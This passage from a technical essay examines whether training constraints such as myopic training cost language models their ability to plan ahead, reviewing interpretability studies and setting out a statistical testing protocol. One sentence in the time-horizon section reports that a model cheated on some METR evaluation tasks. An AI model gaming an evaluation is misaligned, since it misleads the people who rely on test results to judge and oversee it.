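On this evidence, a constraint might lower the chance that a run acquires an ability without ruling it out. Suppose that 90 per cent of ordinary runs learn to plan and 60 per cent of constrained runs do. If a developer trains one model of each kind, there is a 36 per cent chance that only the ordinary model learns to plan. In 58 per cent of cases the two models will match, and in 6 per cent the constrained model will look better. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 32 runs of each design, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest ones.

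### Why small models mislead in both directions

Developers try out a constraint on small models because large ones cost too much. As with Hanna and Ameisen's article task, the trial can make a harmful constraint look safe if neither the constrained model nor the unconstrained one has the ability yet. The same could easily happen with MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K. Du and colleagues trained 28 models smaller than their three main ones, on up to 500 billion tokens, and all 28 stayed close to chance on those four tests.

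A trial can also make a harmless constraint look damaging. In the worked example, a developer who tested only at 10 billion parameters would conclude that the constraint destroys planning, although a model with 70 billion would plan normally. Something similar happened in the Qwen experiment, where many smaller models failed to learn a format that the larger ones learned without difficulty.

Researchers have made this mistake before, blaming a language model's design for a failure that more scale later fixed. Given only one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no such change, as Wei and colleagues recount.

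Repeating small experiments with many seeds partly helps. If a few small runs succeed, the design can represent the ability, and the share of successes should rise with size. Zhao and colleagues found that the first successes appeared at sizes well below the one where most runs succeeded. But if no small run succeeds, the developer still cannot tell whether the constraint has blocked the ability or the models are too small. The penalty may also grow with size, as the myopia gap did in the Pythia models.

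### How often test scores scale predictably

The problem would be minor if scores on most tests followed a simple trend as loss fell. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. It counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

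Sudden improvement was only one of the five irregular patterns, so the figure does not mean that 61 per cent of abilities are emergent. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in the data from Gadre and others but followed a clean trend in another study, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

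The 39 per cent figure does not contradict the perplexity-capability correspondence either, since the correspondence allows irregular paths as long as they are the same for every design. Lourie and colleagues, who rely on the correspondence in their 2026 study, repeat the figure and explain that the difficulty of tuning small models carries over to predicting test scores and gets worse there. In their view, well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

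Xu and colleagues give a more optimistic answer. They argue that a benchmark looks unpredictable because it mixes questions that models learn at different scales. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask several small models each question 100 times and record how often each model gets it right.
2. Group the questions whose success rates change with model size in a similar way.
3. Fit a curve of accuracy against compute to each group, and set aside groups where the small models show no usable trend.
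4. Extrapolate the remaining groups to the large model, and estimate its score on the whole benchmark from its predicted score on those groups.

This method predicted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 per cent. Scores that look erratic as a whole can therefore be quite predictable, at least for ordinary models.

The last step is the least reliable one for a constrained model, because it assumes that performance on the questions with a usable trend predicts performance on the rest, including those that small models cannot yet answer. If a constraint damaged planning and little else, it would mainly lower scores on questions that need planning, and many of those could be among the questions without a usable trend. A relationship fitted to ordinary models would then predict too high a score for the constrained model.

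## Evidence of planning inside models, and how it changes with size

When a small model fails a planning test, its score doesn't show whether it has no planning mechanism or an unreliable one. Researchers can look for a mechanism in the model's internal activations. They have found some planning a word or two ahead in models with a few billion parameters, and this planning is more reliable in larger models. The evidence for longer plans is weaker and varies between models of similar size.

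### Decoding a future word and changing it

The simplest test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a later word from a model's hidden state at an earlier position. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the later word, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's future output, even though the task needs no planning.

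Their definition of latent planning therefore requires a representation to cause the later word (forward planning) and to shape the words before that one (backward planning). To test for either, researchers change the representation while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

A probe can find signs of a plan that an intervention does not confirm. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced every activation at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested this way, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases,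 and usually the animal did not change. The intervention could have missed a plan spread over several positions. But the models also showed little sign of backward planning, because the words they wrote before the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", would suit many animals.

Other researchers have used hidden states to estimate how far ahead models plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models that write out their reasoning and found that hidden states mostly support the next few steps rather than a plan for the whole solution. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning distance depends on the task.

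### Choosing "an" and "is"

Hanna and Ameisen's article task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". Their verb task has 360 subtraction problems about animals, where the model must write "is" if one animal is left and "are" otherwise. All five Qwen-3 models they tested did well on the more common word in each pair, but not on the less common one.

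| Parameters | When the answer needs "an" | When the answer needs "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always choose "a" | Fail |
| 4 billion | Sometimes right | Slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | Right more often, but unreliable | Always right |
| 14 billion | Right over 80% of the time | Always right |

The small models could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the wrong one, these models still gave the right number almost every time, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model was much less accurate after a wrong verb, because it tended to pick a number that agreed with the verb.

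Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also had an effect. Versions of the models without it were slightly better at choosing "an", but they never became reliable at choosing "is", even with 14 billion parameters. In a similar Spanish task, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it.

### What happens when researchers change the planned word

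Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the representations behind these choices. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates one part of each layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. These features activated others that made "an" more likely.

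When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such planning features, the models became less likely to write "an" on items they had previously got right. When they multiplied the features' activity by five on items the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because a model can write the more common article by default.

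They also checked whether the "accountant" features simply favoured the token "an". When they froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. The planned noun therefore seems to influence the article through intermediate features.

The counts of active planning features are consistent with planning developing gradually as models get larger. The smallest models rarely had any of these features active. The two middle-sized models had far fewer active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The largest had many active in both cases.

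In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found signs of planning in even smaller models. They tested 23 models from four series, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they calculated the average difference between a model's activations on questions about each noun, then added that difference to its activations near the end of a new question. In all 23 models, this shifted the answers towards the other noun and the article ("a" or "an") to match, although the effects were generally weaker in smaller models.

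This is compatible with the Qwen-3 results, because a shift in how often a model writes "an" is a much weaker result than reliably writing it when needed. One limitation is that each pair had one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the added difference could carry information about the article as well as the noun.

A smaller experiment examined a similar problem with verbs in the largest Gemma3 model, which has 27 billion parameters. One question said that there were 7 keys but 4 were lost. Changing the activations towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without changing the activations, the model never wrote "1", so the intervention must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. But this question was unusually easy to influence. Across all the test questions with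 an answer of 3, the answer changed to 1 in only 9 per cent of cases.

### Rhyming couplets

The best-known evidence for a longer plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

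When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and had a different structure, so the plan had shaped the words leading up to the rhyme, as backward planning requires. Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

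Recent work suggests that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans to end this couplet with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the couplet as an example, but warns that such descriptions can be wrong. Like a probe, the method shows what an activation seems to contain, which is weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku.

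Small open models do not clearly plan in this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, which finished with "a crunchy habit". The model seemed to find the rhyme late, without planning it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When they changed the features for the sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

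To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the altered one, then had the model complete each while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to reach that rhyme from either line, so the altered line did not lead up to it any better than the original. The larger models mostly seemed to write the line first and look back for the required sound near its end. There were signs of very local planning, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

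Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models they tested, including the Qwen-3 models, chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This suggests that the second line does lead towards its rhyme, so it remains unsettled how much backward planning these models do.

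### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the position that controls the rhyme in 14 models. They replaced the hidden states in every layer at one position with those from a first line that called for a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
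|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Replacing the last word's hidden states is almost the same as giving the model a different first line. A model that looked back at that word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way, so high figures in the first column do not show planning. Replacing the hidden states at the line break is a better test, and only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on those states. Yet probes at the line break could predict the rhyming word in the largest model of every series. Llama-3 70B therefore had the information there but made almost no use of it.

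In the Gemma-3 model, control of the rhyme passed from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in this model and in a Gemma2 model with only 9 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine whether a model stores a rhyme this way.

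The location of the rhyme information matters under a constraint such as myopic training. A rhyme stored at the line break mainly helps with words several tokens later, so it could be a case of pre-caching, which myopic training discourages. A model that attends back to the rhyme word when producing the rhyme depends less on pre-caching.

### How many steps a model can plan

Larger models may plan more reliably without planning much further ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this with the path-star task, asking models for only the first step of the path. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so that it could not learn from easier versions, and counted any accuracy reliably above chance as success.

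A transformer with 1.6 million parameters managed three steps of internal search but failed at four, the number that Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs required. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters managed five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven when it was given examples in its prompt and its written reasoning was turned off.

Models seem to have more trouble learning the procedure than carrying it out. Models that learned from five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. When models learned to write out the search, they solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. A constraint that weakened the training signal for latent planning might therefore reduce its depth even in a very large model.

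### What missing the rarer article costs

The article task shows how a model without a planning mechanism can have nearly the same average loss as one with it. As an estimate, suppose that 18 of every 1,000 tokens in English text are "a" and 3 are "an". A model that can predict that an article comes next, but not which one, will give "an" a probability of one seventh. This uncertainty adds a loss of 1.95 nats on each "an" and 0.15 on each "a".

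If another model always predicted the right article with certainty, its average loss over all tokens would be about 0.0086 nats lower. No real model could do that, because the context often doesn't determine the next word. If the context determines the article in one case out of ten, the difference is about 0.0009 nats. That is a third of the variation between random seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, and it corresponded to about 1 per cent of the compute in the earlier example based on their scaling law.

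Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A model that always writes "a" gets 77 per cent of Hanna and Ameisen's items right but fails every item that needs "an".

Hanna and Ameisen point out that teacher forcing helps keep the loss penalty for not planning low, since a wrongly predicted article does not affect the prediction of the noun. They also suggest that models learn to plan in some situations before others, depending partly on how much planning in each one reduces the loss. This would explain why the Qwen-3 models plan for articles but hardly at all for couplets.

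Choosing the wrong article rarely matters to a user, because the model can often continue with another noun that fits. But a mistake in a rare choice that decides whether a long task succeeds can add just as little to the average loss.

### Trials on models too small to plan

Testing a constraint's effect on planning is informative only if the models are large enough to plan, and the size needed differs between tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model always chose "is" correctly but was still unreliable with "an". A constrained model of that size could therefore pass the verb test even if the constraint would prevent larger models from learning to plan for articles.

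A small trial could be more informative if developers looked inside the unconstrained model first. If boosting the features for a planned noun makes that model write "an", the model already has part of the planning mechanism, and developers can check whether the constrained model has it too. A constrained model without this mechanism might still be able to plan in another way. When Maar and colleagues stopped the largest Gemma3 model from attending to the line break, it still planned its rhymes well because it could attend to the last word instead.

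## How to test for a planning cost that the average misses

A developer can test whether a constraint damages planning by training matched models with and without it, then comparing them on rare tokens and on tasks that need more and more steps. The test has seven parts, and each guards against a different wrong conclusion. Popular long-task benchmarks can't replace this test, because small trial models would score close to zero on them.

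### 1. Train matched models with several seeds

The constrained and ordinary models should be the same size, use the same tokenizer and be trained on the same data in the same order. Otherwise a difference in ability may come from the data. In experiments by Shinnick and colleagues, making about 1 per cent of the data unusual was enough to change multi-hop scores.

Each design also needs its own tuning, because the best learning rate for the ordinary model may work badly for the constrained one. A fair method is to give both designs the same number of tuning runs, choose each design's settings by loss on separate text, and then train the final models with new seeds. Reporting the best tuning run instead would favour the design whose tuning runs happened to go better by chance.

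The number of training runs needed depends on how much planning scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, four runs of each design give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point fall. If it is 4 points, the developer needs about 12 runs of each. A larger set of test questions can't replace additional runs, because it measures one model more precisely but doesn't show how the next run would score.

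Cost limits this part of the test. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, cite a cost of over $50,000 to train one 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At that price, 12 runs of each of the two designs would cost more than $1.2 million, so most of the runs will have to use smaller models.

A useful check is to split the ordinary runs into two groups and run the full comparison on them as if they were different designs. Any apparent damage is noise, and a real effect would have to be larger.

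### 2. Compare loss token by token

Next, the developer runs both models on the same held-out text and records the difference in loss on every token. Using the same text removes variation caused by some passages being harder than others. The developer can then average the differences within slices.

Researchers should fix the rules that define the slices before they see the results, because among 100 slices tested at the usual 5 per cent level, about five will show a significant difference by chance. For planning, a slice might contain the articles before nouns that the context determines, or the first turn in written directions. Arora and colleagues used a rule of this kind to isolate recall in *Zoology*.

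Another method, LongPPL, automatically finds tokens that depend on distant text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) began with a test that required a model to find a number in a long list. Most words in the answer followed from the wording of the question. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it.

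To find such key tokens in ordinary text, they had a strong reference model predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only about the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if it meets two conditions:

- The full text raises its log-probability by more than 2, which multiplies its probability by at least 7.4.
- Its log-probability given the full text is above −2, a probability of at least 13.5 per cent. This excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text.

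If $K$ is the set of key tokens, the model under test gets the score

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Fang and colleagues compared this score with ordinary perplexity on government reports, across a range of long-context models. Lower perplexity should mean higher benchmark scores, so a good measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores.

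| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The weak results for ordinary perplexity show that a general average can reveal little about one particular skill. They don't contradict the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have similar abilities, because these models had different training data.

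The main drawback of LongPPL as a test of planning is that it selects tokens that depend on the distant past. A path-star problem requires planning, but its whole prompt fits within the last 4,096 tokens, so none of its tokens would qualify. The second condition also excludes any token that the reference model cannot predict, including those that need a plan beyond its abilities. LongPPL also works poorly on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to short written reasoning in a comparison of reasoning strategies and found correlations of only 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

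The choice of reference model matters too. Fang and colleagues found that LongPPL could no longer distinguish good long-context models from poor ones when each model selected its own key tokens. If a constrained model selected its own, the tokens it had lost the ability to predict would fail the second condition and drop out of its slice, so the test would miss the damage. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) avoids this by using one reference model to choose the same tokens for every model it compares.

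That set contains only 3,920 tokens, from 49 documents. Samples this small can give erratic results. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because scores on such texts sometimes spike, but a larger sample is a better remedy. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used 10,000 documents and found 4.7 million key tokens, or 1.42 per cent of the text. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole documents.

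*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* also defines a control slice of tokens that the reference model predicts well, and predicts better from the nearby text alone. These make up 25.2 per cent of its text. If a constraint raises loss equally on both slices, it has probably made the model worse in general. But distant text also helps the model predict tokens other than the key tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved predictions for over 40 per cent of tokens in almost all settings. A slice with a sharp threshold misses the many small gains, so the developer should also report the loss on the remaining tokens.

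The same approach could be adapted to planning, though this is a suggestion and not an established method. A developer could train a pair of reference models, one ordinary and one myopic, separate from the models under test, and mark the tokens that the ordinary one predicts much better. If the pair included the models under test, chance differences between those models would influence which tokens go into the slice, and the gap would look too large.

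Good predictions on a slice do not prove that a model can complete a task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applied a context-extension method to Llama-2-7B. On arithmetic texts of 8,192 tokens, perplexity fell from over 100 to 4.39, but the model still did not succeed on the long problems. The remaining parts of the test therefore measure what the models can do.

### 3. Match the models on compute, then on loss

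Models trained with and without the constraint can be compared at equal compute to measure the full harm it does to performance, or at equal loss to test whether planning suffered more than other abilities.

To match the loss, it is safer to train some ordinary models on a smaller budget, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, than to take an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and an earlier checkpoint has missed that stage, which can make the comparison misleading. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule affected mathematics scores even at equal loss.

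Testing each design at two or three budgets is better than at one, because the developer can then plot planning accuracy against loss and see whether the constrained models plan less accurately than ordinary models at the same loss.

The two models' losses will never match exactly. If accuracy rises by 1 point for every 0.01-nat drop in loss, a mismatch of 0.003 nats, about the usual variation between seeds, changes the expected accuracy by 0.3 points, which is too little to explain a large gap. The same mismatch matters more near a threshold, where accuracy may rise much faster. The ordinary model will also have seen less data if it reached the loss sooner, so a planning test should supply any facts needed to answer its questions.

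### 4. Use tasks that differ only in the number of steps

A graded task comes in versions that need one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Both models should easily solve the easiest version and fail the hardest. Somewhere in between, each model will succeed about half the time, which is where a difference between them is easiest to see.

Everything else should stay the same across versions. In path-star, for example, lengthening the path also lengthens the list of edges, so a model may fail because the prompt is longer. A developer can add extra chains of nodes to the shorter problems until every prompt has the same number of edges. The extra chains must look like the rest of the graph, or the model may learn to ignore them. The number of choices at the first step should also stay constant, so that guessing gives the same score in each version.

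Two control tasks help identify the cause of a failure. A version of the task that needs only one lookup tests whether the model can find information in the prompt, and a version that supplies the plan tests whether it can follow one. If the constrained model also does badly on these controls, the damage isn't specific to planning.

In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) used a similar control. Their models had to combine two to four facts from fictional documents. In a separate test, three of the models extracted at least 80 per cent of the relevant names and dates, but their success at combining facts ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Poor retrieval alone therefore could not explain the failures.

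But their study used too few problems to reliably detect anything but a large difference. Each model attempted 15 multi-hop problems in each condition. Working alone, Mixtral solved 40 per cent and a Llama-3 model solved 33 per cent, each with a standard error of about 12 points. With samples this small, a difference would have to be about 50 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

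### Sample sizes

Suppose that two models answer separate sets of $n$ questions. Let $d$ be the true difference in accuracy and $\bar p$ the average of the two accuracies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

questions per model. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent takes about 1,570, and a fall from 50 to 40 per cent takes about 390. Halving the difference makes the test roughly four times as large.

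Giving both models the same questions can reduce these numbers a great deal. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. If $\psi$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, the requirement becomes

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{\psi}{d^2}$$

| Questions that only one model gets right | To detect a fall from 50% to 45% | To detect a fall from 50% to 40% |
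|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 | 390 |
| 30% | 940 | 240 |
| 20% | 630 | 160 |

The first row describes models whose successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Models trained on the same data will often succeed on the same questions, which puts them in one of the lower rows. In the last row, for a fall in accuracy from 50 to 45 per cent, only the unconstrained model succeeds on 12.5 per cent of the questions, and only the constrained model succeeds on another 7.5 per cent.

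A fall in accuracy is much harder to detect when accuracy starts low. If the ordinary model gets 1 per cent right and a constraint removes a tenth of its successes, accuracy falls to 0.9 per cent. On 1,570 questions, the models would average about 16 and 14 correct answers, a difference well within chance variation. Detecting that fall without pairing would take about 148,000 questions per model. Detecting even a fall by half, to 0.5 per cent, would take about 4,700. If the model started at 50 per cent, the same change in the odds of success would lower its accuracy to 33 per cent, which would take about 140 questions to detect.

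A short test may also record no successes, and the developer might then conclude that the ordinary model lacked the ability. Scores close to 100 per cent cause a similar problem, because there are very few failures to compare.

Repeated attempts at one question give less information about the overall success rate than the same number of attempts at different questions. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses GPT-5 to illustrate what a 50 per cent success rate means. The model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of a certain length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, attempting every task six times gives only as much information about the overall rate as attempting 1.4 times as many tasks once each.

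### 5. Score partial progress and repeated attempts

Users care about exact success, but small models may succeed too rarely for this measure to be useful. A more sensitive score can show whether a model is getting closer to a correct solution. For a path-finding problem, the score might be the probability of the correct first step. For Countdown, it might be the number of equations the model writes before it can no longer reach the target.

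Koh and colleagues found that a finer score than accuracy can help even at 1 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, their model of that size had noisy accuracy that tended to fall as training continued, although larger models improved steadily. But the small model's loss on solutions written by a much stronger model fell smoothly.

The full method, rBridge, also gives more weight to tokens to which the stronger model gave high probability, so that steps of the argument count more than layout. Across six benchmarks, it predicted the results of models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters better on average than the alternatives tested.

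This kind of score can miss a planning failure because, under teacher forcing, a model can have a low loss on nearly all of a solution without being able to begin it. The weights may make this worse, since a strong model may be less confident when choosing between several reasonable openings. The developer should therefore report the loss on the deciding tokens separately and also have the models write complete answers of their own.

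Repeated attempts show whether a good plan is still within reach. If a model makes $m$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, an unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 sampled answers are right, the estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts is 19 per cent. A constrained model that falls behind on one attempt but catches up after ten still gives good answers a useful amount of probability. If it stays behind after hundreds of attempts, it probably gives those answers very little.

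Guessing can inflate the success rate over repeated attempts. On a graph with five arms, a model that picks arms at random will find the right one within ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts are therefore informative only on tasks where lucky guesses are rare, such as those that require several correct choices in a row.

### 6. Fine-tune both models briefly

A model may score low because it lacks an ability, or only because the prompt did not bring it out. Small pretrained models often fail because they do not identify the task or they answer in the wrong format. Briefly fine-tuning both models on the same examples gives them a chance to learn the task's form.

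Changing the prompt can also raise scores substantially without any training. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with the recurrent model Mamba. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. On six tasks that required finding information in a text, the transformer averaged 47.8 per cent and Mamba 34.7. When the text and question appeared twice in the prompt, the scores rose to 57.8 and 46.5. The original prompts had therefore greatly understated what both models could do, and the repetition narrowed the gap only from 13.1 to 11.3 points.

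The fine-tuning result is easier to interpret if the developer plots accuracy against the number of examples. If the gap closes after a few dozen examples, the constrained model probably had most of the ability already. If it takes many thousands, the model may have learned the ability from scratch. The developer can also fine-tune only on short problems and test on longer ones, where success can't come from copying the examples. Here too, each model needs its own learning rate for fine-tuning.

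If the model was trained with a constraint on gradients, the developer should fine-tune it once with the constraint still in place and once without it. The run without the constraint shows whether users could restore the planning ability, and the run with it shows what the model can do if the constraint has to stay for safety reasons.

To test latent planning, the examples should contain answers without written reasoning. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found that models learn to write out a search far more easily than to carry it out internally. Fine-tuning on written solutions could therefore close the gap without improving latent planning.

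### 7. Repeat the test at several sizes

A gap measured at one model size could grow, shrink or disappear in larger models. Seeing a trend requires at least three sizes, all trained with the same amount of data per parameter. The smallest model should already have some of the ability, even if it succeeds only on the easiest version of the task.

A gap in accuracy can shrink because both models approach 100 per cent. A better measure is the number of steps at which each model succeeds half the time. If ordinary models reach three, four and six steps as size increases, and constrained models reach two and a half, three and four, the gap grows from half a step to two steps. The gap in accuracy on three-step tasks alone might still almost vanish at the largest size.

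The margins of error matter as much as the trend. If the developer does only two runs at the largest size, the gap may appear to grow because of one unlucky run. The report should show every run, not only the averages.

### Why time horizons suit finished agents

METR's time horizon applies the same idea to much larger tasks, with human working time in place of steps. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which it should succeed half the time. It is not the length of time for which the model can work. METR fits a curve of the form

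$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$. The horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or $2^{a/b}$. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each model works through them with tools, such as the ability to run code, and makes six attempts at each.

Time horizons have grown quickly, and by 2026 they were too long for the existing tests to measure reliably. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR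 counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, including some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did worse on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

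These results are informative about what finished agents can do, but the method would not work for comparing two small pretraining runs. A model with 1 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining would fail nearly all of the tasks, whether or not it had lost the ability to plan. The tasks also require knowledge of programming, skill with tools and recovery from mistakes, so a difference in horizon would not show that planning was the cause. An agent can also write its plans down, which may hide a loss of latent planning.

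The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Slight damage from a constraint could cut a 30-minute horizon to a few minutes, but would shorten a horizon of several hours by a much smaller proportion.

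Time horizon estimates are too uncertain for small comparisons. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors changed the rate of doubling by less than 10 per cent, because they affect old and new models alike. The horizon is therefore useful for following progress over several years, but too imprecise to detect a 5-point fall in success.

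Testing a model without written reasoning comes closer to measuring latent planning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 sets of problems, requiring it to answer immediately. The paper estimated that Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra also correctly answered every lookup question with up to ten linked steps.

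The estimate shows how much a ceiling can distort such a measure. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. The fitted horizon on the 31 short-answer sets was 2.5 hours, but it fell to 19 minutes when the evaluators added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all. A graded planning test needs real problems that neither model can solve, so that evaluators don't have to make this assumption.

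### A worked report on an invented constraint

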